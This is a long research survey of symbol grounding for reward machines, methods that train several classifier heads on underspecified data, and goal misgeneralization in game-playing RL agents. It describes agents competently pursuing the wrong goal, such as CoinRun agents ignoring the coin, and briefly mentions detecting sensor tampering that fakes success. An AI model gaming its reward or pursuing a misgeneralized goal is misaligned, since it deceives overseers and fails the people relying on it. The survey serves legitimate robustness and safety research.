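| Steps | Gold, digging in one cell | Coffee, staying in one cell | A chore done, waiting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
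| 2 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Correct at every step | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The coffee column assumes that the sensor repeats its mistakes, for instance by always classifying a brown vase as coffee. If the errors were independent, three detections in a row would justify a probability above 0.99, which is more than the 0.96 in the table. The method is therefore wrong in both cases. It treats each reading as a separate cup that may or may not be there, instead of combining the readings as evidence about one cup.

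The method also cannot correct an earlier mistake. In a proof from the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, an agent first gives a symbol a 50 per cent chance of being true, then makes an observation that shows it was false all along. The estimate should drop to zero, but it stays at 50 per cent or more because the machine has no transition back to its first state.

### What the agents did

To test the three trackers, the researchers trained detectors for each of three simulated environments on 2,000 labelled episodes of random behaviour. For the gold mine, they set the probabilities by hand. The agents received the true reward during training. The table describes typical behaviour in three of the four environments.

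| Tracking method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Reverses through red lights | Goes in and does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Stays outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several different cells | Waits for green | Goes in and does the chores |

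In the traffic task, the agent drives through a junction to collect a package and is penalized for running a red light only when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when reversing. Because the light is red less than half the time, the naive tracker always records no violation. Treating the more likely outcome as certain happened to help in the kitchen task. Each chore was probably not done, so the tracker marked them all as not done, and the agent went in to check.

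The true reward did not correct these failures, probably because the learner assigns a single value to "believes it has gold", averaged over the times it has gold and the times it has pyrite. This average makes the nearby pyrite look worthwhile.

In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, one of 18, and then enter a portal. Agents learned this with any of the three trackers, although only temporal dependency modelling tracked the reward machine accurately on random behaviour. The detectors' outputs were uncertain mostly when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and a trained agent could reduce the uncertainty by driving closer.

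Temporal dependency modelling did about as well in every task as an agent with the true labels, while a network with memory but no reward machine made little progress. The result is less encouraging for transfer, because in the traffic and kitchen tasks the researchers kept training the detectors on newly labelled data as the policy changed, so the detectors never faced an unfamiliar situation. Temporal dependency modelling also predicts the state of one particular machine, so a new task needs a new model. Detectors for single symbols are less accurate here, but a designer can reuse them in any machine that contains those symbols.

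### When the machine is unknown too

Verginis and colleagues have the agent learn the labels, the machine and the policy together. The algorithm stores the probability that each symbol applies to each cell and updates it by Bayes' rule. For example, a sensor might report an office 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there is not. If the probability that a cell is an office starts at 0.5, one positive reading raises it to 0.8 and a second to 0.94. Meanwhile, the algorithm looks for the smallest machine that explains the rewards so far under the most likely labels. If the label probabilities shift by more than a set amount, it discards the machine and the learned policy values and starts again.

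Each probability belongs to a cell rather than a moment, so repeated readings count as evidence about a single fact. They still mislead the agent if the sensor makes the same mistake every time. The proof that the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent reward machine and a successful policy excludes this case by assuming that, after a finite time, the estimated labels are more likely to be right than wrong. In experiments, the algorithm converged faster than a version that never updated its label probabilities and faster than two standard methods without reward machines. The reward machine would still be useful in a new building, but the table of cells would not.

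Parac and colleagues instead take the noisy detector as given and learn only the machine and the policy. Their method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible label sequences from the probabilities recorded in each episode. A logic-learning program then searches for a short machine that explains most of these sequences, giving more weight to the frequent ones. If the machine is wrong too often about which episodes ended in success or failure, the program learns a new one. This requires knowing for certain how each episode ended.

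The researchers tested Prob-IRM with detections that were 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable. Its agents mostly did as well as agents that had the correct machine from the start, though they took longer to train. An older method that ignores noise did much worse when the sensors were unreliable. At 80 per cent reliability, Prob-IRM's agents learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five, because recordings of successes without label errors became too rare.

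In one test, the learned machine did better than the correct one. All the sensors were noisy, and under the correct machine each step added a little to the estimated probability that the task was finished. Episodes ended as soon as this estimate reached a half, which was often too early. The false probability grew more slowly under the learned machine. A learned machine can therefore suit a particular set of noisy sensors better than the machine that states the goal correctly, but it may not remain better with other sensors.

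Parac and colleagues describe a limitation that matters more for transfer. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee, the simplest machine consistent with all the data is "go to the office", and Prob-IRM would learn it. In a building with a second entrance, the agent would arrive without coffee and treat the task as done.

### Learning what the symbols look like

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, study the opposite case, in which the agent knows the automaton but not what its symbols look like. Their test world is a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. Each of these has its own symbol, and a fifth symbol marks empty cells. One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order.

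A neural network gives each observation a probability for every symbol. The automaton's rules, written as one matrix M for each symbol, turn these into probabilities for the machine's states:

q_new = Σ p(symbol) × (q_old M_symbol)

Here q lists the probabilities of the machine's states, and the sum runs over the symbols. The program predicts the reward from q, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the rewards the agent receives. Suppose the machine in the coffee task also gave a small reward for picking up coffee. The robot enters a room, and the network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.2 based on a picture of the room. If the small reward arrives, training raises the probability of "coffee" for that picture.

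The method needs rewards along the way. With a reward only at the end, the network would learn nothing from a failed attempt at the three-object task, and from a successful one it would learn only that the last picture contained one of the three objects. The researchers therefore based the reward on how far the machine was from its final state, which divided its eight states into four reward levels.

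The agent observed its coordinates in one version of the grid and 64-by-64-pixel images in the other. In both versions, agents with neural reward machines usually earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network and no automaton. They earned nearly as much as agents that had the true grounding from the start, especially with coordinates. These scores measure reward on the training task, where some wrong groundings also earn full reward.

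### Swapping two symbols

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong grounding that fits all the data. Umili and colleagues define it as a renaming of the symbols that leaves every reward in the data unchanged. For example, suppose an agent has swapped the symbols a and b, and a task gives a reward of 1 for completion. If the task is "eventually a and eventually b", the swap is a reasoning shortcut because the order of the symbols doesn't affect the reward. If the task is "a and later b", the swap changes the reward for any episode in which a and b each occur once, at different times, so data containing such an episode rules it out.

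| Places visited | "Eventually a and eventually b" | Same task, symbols swapped | "a and later b" | Same task, symbols swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap never changes the reward in the first task, so the agent can't detect it from any amount of experience with that task. In the second task, the agent can detect the swap as soon as it has visited both places.

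Suppose the symbol a stands for the mail room and b for the kitchen. A delivery robot that swaps the two could carry out "visit a and b" perfectly for years. If the manager then told it never to enter b, it would stay out of the mail room instead of the kitchen. This ambiguity resembles the mirror map of the corridor, which also went undetected in any task that was the same in both directions. A related ambiguity arises in image classification when several interpretations fit the same training labels.

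Symbols that the task does not mention are even less certain. If there are five symbols and the task uses only a and b, the network can label each of the other three as any of those three without changing the reward. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps for "a and later b", one of which is correct, and 54 for the task without an order. An agent could therefore master the ordered task without being able to tell lava from an empty cell.

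### Finding the shortcuts that no data can remove

Some shortcuts disappear when the agent gathers more varied experience. Umili and colleagues give an algorithm that finds those that would remain even if the agent had seen every possible sequence of symbols. With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map symbols to symbols, and the algorithm begins with all of them as candidates:

1. For every candidate, run the machine on each sequence of length one, and again on the renamed sequence. Discard the candidate if the rewards differ.
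2. Extend the sequences of the surviving candidates by one symbol and compare again.
3. Stop extending a sequence once both runs have reached states that the machine can never leave, because nothing that follows can make a difference. Also leave out any extension that changes the machine's state in neither run.
4. When no sequences are left to extend, the surviving maps are the correct one and the unremovable shortcuts.

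For the task "a and later b", the first round does not rule out the swap if the machine rewards only completion, because no single symbol completes the task. The sequence "a, b" rules it out in the second round. If the machine also rewards progress, the sequence "a" is enough to rule it out.

For tasks that combined ordered and unordered visits, an average of 27.3 maps remained, including the correct one. For tasks that also had places to avoid, the average was 6, probably because these tasks constrain more of the symbols. The algorithm took 0.6 seconds or less on average, compared with roughly 400 seconds for checking every map separately.

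A designer could use this algorithm before training to see which symbols a task leaves ambiguous, and then add a second task that distinguishes them. But the algorithm considers only renamings that apply everywhere. A network that recognises the coffee counter by the poster behind it has not renamed any symbols, so its grounding would pass the check but fail when someone moves the poster.

### Grounding with vision-language models

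Models trained on large collections of pictures and text can ground symbols without relying on the task's rewards. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures of the traffic grid and asked it for the colour of the agent's cell. Without extra training, GPT-4o worked almost as well for the naive and independent trackers as a detector trained on true labels. The pictures were clean computer drawings, so this was an easy test.

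*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* uses a small set of labelled recordings to train a detector for each symbol. A user can then set any task that a reward machine can express in those symbols, and the agent computes its own reward from the detectors. On an image-based grid and a simulated robot, the agent produced behaviour that never appeared in the recordings and did better than methods that learned whole tasks at once. These tests combined the symbols in new ways but did not change the symbols or what they looked like.

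*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. A language model writes both the symbols and the machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model identifies which symbols are true in each picture. Vision-language models sometimes score a picture higher just for coming later in a sequence, so the machine keeps track of the order and lets the model judge pictures one at a time.

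The tracker allows for the model's mistakes by using how often it detects each symbol correctly and how often it reports it falsely. It also uses physical constraints that the researchers describe in words. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, the tracker won't count the task as complete because of a false report of "drawer open" while the drawer is still locked. Agents succeeded more often with this method than with earlier rewards from vision-language models on grid navigation, robot manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world.

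The error rates come from comparing the model's answers with true labels on sample recordings, so anyone moving the system to a new environment would still have to label some data there. The tracker handles each step's error separately, so if the model mistook the same vase for coffee in every frame, the estimate would still rise.

Self-generated rewards carry a further risk. The mining robot received the true reward in training, so it could learn that pyrite earns nothing. An agent that rewards itself through its own detector has no such feedback. If the detector misclassifies pyrite as gold, the agent will learn to collect pyrite.

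### No instance, or several candidates

In these experiments, the symbols suited the environment, whether researchers or a language model chose them, and the environment contained everything the task required. The researchers also assumed that one labelling function was correct. Li and colleagues make this explicit in their 2025 paper, where a true labelling function exists but the agent cannot observe it. Under that assumption, the results show that an agent can often recover most of what it loses to noise, and can sometimes learn the grounding from rewards alone.

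None of these studies tests an agent in a world where a symbol has no instance. Suppose the robot's new building has no coffee. With a perfect detector, the machine would stay in "no coffee yet" and every plan would be worth zero, as it is for the agent that finds no type-6 tokens in its new physics. An imperfect detector could hide the problem. If it gave "coffee" a 1 per cent chance at every step, independent belief updating would put the probability of having coffee at 63 per cent after 100 steps. The network of Umili and colleagues must divide a total probability of 1 among its known symbols, so it would have to label any unfamiliar object with one of them.

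Suppose the request is for coffee, and the building has an espresso bar, a vending machine and a jar of instant coffee. A tracker can represent uncertainty about which room contains the jar, and another look could resolve it. But better perception would not settle whether instant coffee satisfies the request. A language model could pick an answer when it writes the symbols, much as GIFT treats clay as a substitute for a paintbrush. These experiments score agents against a single correct labelling, however, so they cannot measure how well a system chooses between several defensible ones.

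## Classifier experiments that train several readings of the same labels

A system whose training data fit several goals could keep more than one of them until it learns which is right. A classifier that answers "delivered" or "not delivered" is a reward function with two values, so researchers can test this idea on classifiers without training a robot. In the usual experiment, two features always occur together in the labelled data but sometimes occur separately in new, unlabelled data.

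*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A network can sort them by animal or by background. Both rules fit every label, but they give different answers for a cow in the desert. The task is therefore underspecified, like the task that left two symbols interchangeable. Underspecification also happens by accident. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier could score well by detecting drains and then miss patients who had not been treated yet.

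Ordinary training finds only one rule that fits the labels, usually the easiest to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this tendency for a simple artificial task. Training several networks separately does little to find other rules, because the networks tend to learn the same easy one.

How much the new data can help depends on the *disagreement rate*, the share of new cases on which the two rules give different answers. If 30 out of 100 new photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the rate is 0.3. At a rate of zero, the new data cannot distinguish the rules.

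### Finding the rules, then choosing one

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, has two stages:

1. **Diversify.** A network gets two or more output layers, called heads, which share the rest of the network. Every head learns to reproduce the labels. An extra loss pushes the heads to give different answers on the unlabelled data.
2. **Disambiguate.** A person labels a few of the new cases on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the head that gets most of them right.

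If one head has learned to classify by the animal and the other by the background, a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. Labelling photographs at random also works but takes more effort, because at a disagreement rate of 0.1 both heads give the same answer on nine out of ten photographs. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at a heat map of the parts of a picture that each head relies on.

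Disagreement between the heads is a better guide to which cases to label than a single model's uncertainty. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that a model that has learned a spurious feature can be confidently wrong about cases that break the correlation. Labeling only the cases where the model is uncertain would therefore miss the most useful ones.

### Three ways to make the heads differ

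DivDis makes the heads' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Its loss is the mutual information between the answers over the new data:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a and b are the two heads' answers, and the sum runs over all four combinations. The loss is zero when the answers are independent, and equally high when the heads always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues penalize constant disagreement because a head that reverses every answer of another head is still using the same feature. An optional second term keeps each head's overall share of "cow" answers close to an expected value, so that a head can't answer "cow" to every new example.

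D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training", instead asks for as much disagreement as possible. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train one model in the ordinary way. They then train another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the new data. The penalty for each new case is

A = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the two models differ. If both are 90 per cent sure of "cow", it is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model is 90 per cent sure of "camel" instead, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The reasoning is about the worst case. Since nobody knows the right rule, the second model should be as far from the first as the labels allow. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after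 the other because training them together was unstable.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement on only some of the new cases. They treat the problem as a case of model splintering, the breakdown of concepts that Armstrong describes. Their method, ACE, which researchers have also applied to the video game CoinRun, requires the user to set a lower bound on the disagreement rate. With 100 new photographs and a bound of 0.1, the program picks the five for which "cow" from head one and "camel" from head two is most probable, and the five for which the reverse is most probable. It trains the heads to give those answers confidently and leaves the other 90 photographs alone. For a photograph in the first group, the loss is

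−log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel)

The program selects again at every training step, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into two distinct rules. In most of the experiments, the bound starts at zero and rises gradually.

Each loss builds in an assumption about the disagreement rate. Suppose training has succeeded, and one head follows the animal, the other follows the background, and each is 99 per cent sure of every answer. Suppose also that cows and camels are equally common, as are the two kinds of exception. The table gives the penalty, calculated with natural logarithms, that each loss would still assign to this correct pair of heads.

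| Disagreement rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. DivDis favours the correct pair at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a rate of 1. At any other rate, each method pushes the heads away from the correct pair. ACE accepts the correct pair as long as the method's bound is no higher than the true rate. Daniels and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for two rules. They also note that a low penalty for the correct pair doesn't guarantee that training will find it, because the penalty for wrong pairs can be just as low.

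### Results from 2022

The standard test, Waterbirds, uses pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues kept only water birds on water and land birds on land in the labelled data. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a method's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while two separately trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. Letting a person choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. With four labelled examples from the new data, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128.

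Another test joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, and the network is meant to classify by vehicle. Ordinary networks learn the digit because it is easier, so they are right only half the time once digits and vehicles combine freely. DivDis scored over 75 per cent, and one label was enough to find its better head. D-BAT scored 73.3 per cent. In a separate test on digits whose colour matched their shape in training, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent.

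The methods also improved accuracy on datasets where nobody had deliberately added a spurious feature. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. In tests by Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT scored 93.1 per cent and ordinary training 80.3 per cent. But on a collection of everyday objects in different visual styles, D-BAT improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

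When the labelled data do contain exceptions, looking for them can work better than training several rules. In a test of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the spurious feature, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 per cent. An older method that gives extra weight to likely exceptions reached 81.1 per cent with group labels to tune its settings, but 40.6 per cent without them.

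### A square with two rules

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small geometric example to show how the choice of unlabelled data changes what DivDis and D-BAT find. The data are points in a square, and a rule is a straight line through the centre that separates class 1 from class 0. The true rule assigns class 1 to the right half, while the spurious rule assigns it to the bottom half. The labelled points all lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree.

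| Quarter | Training label | True rule | Spurious rule | Diagonal rule | Reverse of spurious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | none | 1 | 0 | half 0, half 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | none | 0 | 1 | half 0, half 1 | 0 |

Benoit and colleagues assume that a hypothesis trained in the ordinary way has learned the spurious rule, and ask which rule each loss leads the next hypothesis to learn. For a fair comparison, they use a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one at a time, as D-BAT does.

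At a disagreement rate of 1, all the unlabelled points lie in the top-right and bottom-left quarters. D-BAT needs a rule that fits the labels and contradicts the spurious rule at every one of these points, and only the true rule does both. DivDis needs a rule that is independent of the spurious rule, so the two should agree at half of these points. The true rule agrees with the spurious one at none of them, so those two rules are completely dependent. DivDis therefore selects the diagonal, which cuts both unlabelled quarters in half.

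At a disagreement rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly. The true rule now agrees with the spurious rule on half of them, and DivDis finds it. D-BAT still penalizes agreement everywhere, including in the quarters where both rules are right. The only line that disagrees with the spurious rule everywhere is its reverse, which gets every training label wrong. The proof assumes that the models are completely certain of their answers, which makes the penalty for any agreement infinite, so D-BAT learns the reversed rule however the two parts of the loss are weighted. In practice, D-BAT also learns it if the disagreement term has a large enough weight.

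Between these rates, the line that DivDis finds turns steadily from the diagonal, at 45 degrees, to the vertical. At a disagreement rate of 0.75, it is at about 56 degrees. Over the whole square, the diagonal rule classifies 75 per cent of points correctly, while the reverse of the spurious rule classifies 50 per cent correctly, the same as the spurious rule.

The proof doesn't cover the usual form of DivDis, which trains its heads together. In experiments on the same square, that form also found the true rule when the rate was 0.5 and missed it when the rate was 1. Networks that could learn curved boundaries gave much the same results as classifiers limited to straight lines.

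### Unsuitable data and unsuitable networks

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in the pictures of digits and vehicles. Each method did best at the disagreement rate predicted by the example, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. Changing the weight of the disagreement term didn't make up for the loss. The differences were much smaller for hair colour in the celebrity photographs. As the disagreement rate fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT dropped from 84.6 to 82.8 per cent, while the one-at-a-time version of DivDis rose from 84.8 to 86.1 per cent. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but choosing the wrong method for these photographs would have lowered accuracy by only a few points.

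The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of data. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of network design and pretraining. On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.5 per cent with the best combination and 49.4 per cent with the next best. They reported that using the second-best model typically lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. The best choice also depended on the task. The network that gave DivDis its best result on everyday objects scored only 22.7 per cent on Waterbirds.

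The best of these Waterbirds scores is well below the 82.4 per cent that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and switched off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies in training, so the original result may depend partly on these details.

Which network works best also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two spurious rules, one that a simple network tends to learn and one that ResNet18, an image-processing network, tends to learn. They paired the same labelled data, which fitted both spurious rules and the true one, with different sets of unlabelled data. In one set, the true rule always contradicted the rule that the simple network tends to learn, and D-BAT scored 89.2 per cent with the simple network and 56.7 per cent with ResNet18. In another, the true rule contradicted the one that ResNet18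 tends to learn, and the scores were 55.4 and 77.0 per cent respectively.

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from training more heads in the hope that one would learn the right rule. With two, three, four and five heads, the second-best network for DivDis on Waterbirds scored 49.4, 51.7, 49.6 and 48.4 per cent. With as many as 64, DivDis got worse, apparently because its loss averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to minimise.

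They also prove that diversity alone can't guarantee success. For example, if the correct labels for four new photographs are 1111, the labellings 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110 are very diverse, since any two differ on at least half of the photographs. Yet none gets more than two right. The same construction for 1,024 photographs gives 2,047 diverse labellings that all do no better than guessing. A flexible network could produce any of these labellings while fitting the training labels. In practice, networks learn some patterns more readily than others, and the methods succeed when this inductive bias happens to favour the intended rule.

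These problems all affect the first stage, and the second stage cannot fix them. By labeling an image of a cow in the desert, a person can choose between a rule based on the animal and one based on the background. If neither head has learned to recognize the animal, the person can only choose the less harmful of two wrong rules.

### ACE at different disagreement rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets of points, images and text, at disagreement rates from 0.1 to 1. They scored how well the heads learned both the intended rule and the spurious one. They used the test labels to decide which head represented which rule, so the scores provide little evidence about how easily a user could choose between the heads.

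DivDis did best at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a rate of 1, as the theory predicts. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose, probably because it learns from only a small share of the cases on which the rules differ. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did badly at lower rates. D-BAT was weak on many of the datasets. Daniels and colleagues suspect that this happened when both features were about equally easy to learn, because the first model then uses a mixture of the two, and a second model trained to contradict that mixture doesn't learn a clean rule.

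They also ran the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the labelled data includes some waterbirds on land and some landbirds on water. The background column shows how well each method learned to tell water from land, although the training labels gave only the type of bird.

| Method | Accuracy on birds (%) | Accuracy on backgrounds (%) | Worst-group accuracy on birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
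| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The gap in worst-group accuracy between ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation between runs. ACE's clearer advantage is that it also learned to classify the pictures by background well. If the user had wanted that classification instead, ACE would have had a usable rule, and DivDis a much poorer one.

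Changing the bound from 0.5 to 0.1 removed nearly all of ACE's advantage over ordinary training in the worst group. A user without labels for the new data doesn't know the true disagreement rate, so Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and measuring the loss on held-out data for each. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true rate and then jump, as it does in the last column of the table of penalties. This signal was very clear on artificial images and weaker on real photographs. The method takes many training runs. It may also work less well on other data, because the researchers used the true rates and test results to help choose the cut-off for a "jump".

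Daniels and colleagues also used ACE to detect corrupted measurements, where an agent makes sensors report a success that didn't happen. ACE came close to the best specialised method on one benchmark and clearly beat two simple methods on the other.

### Looking for a single robust rule

Other recent methods return a single classifier. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) starts with a fully trained model, alters each training image slightly and records whether the model's prediction changes. This helps to identify images that are exceptions to the spurious rule, and a second round of training gives those images more weight. On ordinary Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the researchers supplied the true groups. That is higher than ACE's 70.9 per cent, although the training set-ups differ. But giving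 more weight to exceptions cannot help when every cow in the labelled data stands on grass, because there are no exceptions to find.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains a single model for the worst case among a set of plausible new environments. With very little unlabelled data from the new environment, the method improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on the celebrity photographs. Because there is only one model, the user has no second head to switch to if it relies on the wrong feature.

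### Treating disagreement as a warning

A system can also keep all its hypotheses and distrust its answer when they disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five kinds of object, then showed them pictures of unfamiliar things. Ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 90 per cent, while the D-BAT groups mostly gave probabilities below 70 per cent. The D-BAT groups were slightly less accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2 per cent compared with 92 per cent.

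Later work uses disagreement between heads mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to develop different biases on unlabelled data and treats cases where they disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear satellite or aerial images and disagree on blurred ones, so that unfamiliar images are easier to detect.

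Such a warning could keep a delivery robot from making a mistake, but it would not complete the delivery. In the earlier example of parcels with orange labels, suppose half of the objects in the new mail room are plain parcels or orange folders. A robot with one head for parcels and another for orange labels would have to ask for help with each of those objects, although one answer might be enough to choose between the heads.

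### New data that look too different

The heads can also satisfy the training loss without learning a second feature. Suppose the new mail room has brighter lighting than the old one. A head could detect orange labels in dim pictures and their absence in bright ones. It would fit every training label and contradict the first head on every new picture, but would have learned nothing about parcels. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to find diverse features when distinguishing the new data from the old is easier than learning another feature.

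Daniels and colleagues report a related limit for ACE: its heads may disagree over unrelated features as long as they still fit the labels. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal descriptions of old and new data, but they haven't tested this with ACE. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a form of disagreement training that needs no separate set of new data. This removes the contrast between old and new data, but if parcels and orange labels always appear together in the old data, no example there could separate them.

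In the test with digits and vehicles, D-BAT's accuracy depended on the choice of unlabelled data. It fell from 73.3 to 58.0 per cent when Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other things, such as frogs and cats. On coloured digits, accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent when the unlabelled pictures showed digits absent from the training data.

The delivery robot could face bigger changes than a change in lighting. If its new camera mirrored the picture or added a visible border, a head could detect the change even more easily. If the robot switched from pictures to a list of surfaces and masses, the same network could not take both the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data as input, and somebody would have to supply a state correspondence before any of these methods could start.

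## Game-playing agents that learned a different goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right. Suppose the delivery robot trains on many floors, but the office that ordered the parcel is always in the north-east corner. On a new floor, the office is in the middle. The robot steers round the furniture to the north-east corner and waits there with the parcel. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied failures of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. This differs from a faulty reward model, because the robot received the true reward for every training delivery. It also differs from a loss of skill, such as driving into walls. Goal misgeneralization can do more harm than a loss of skill,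 because a competent agent can pursue a bad goal much more effectively.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new environment, with at most a little extra training. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so it can apply even if nothing in the network represents a goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

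CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The experiment is still the standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it.

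When 2 per cent of the training levels, which would be about 2,000, had randomly placed coins, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent also ran to the end of each level. It scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently collected the visible coins by accident. Training with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere.

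"Run to the end" could still mean several things, so Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Apparently, the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value getting to the wall, but neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

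Researchers designed CoinRun's test to produce this failure, but Shah and colleagues also describe an unplanned case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When a new partner always visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

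### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a network can find a yellow line by checking either the red or the green grid alone. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went for the line. They had probably learned to look for green, although their behavior looked like a preference for shape.

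These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their training levels. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green line. That preference explained a little over half of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Out of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

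Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some of them in two stages with different goals. They then gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between, many of them new. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original maze result.

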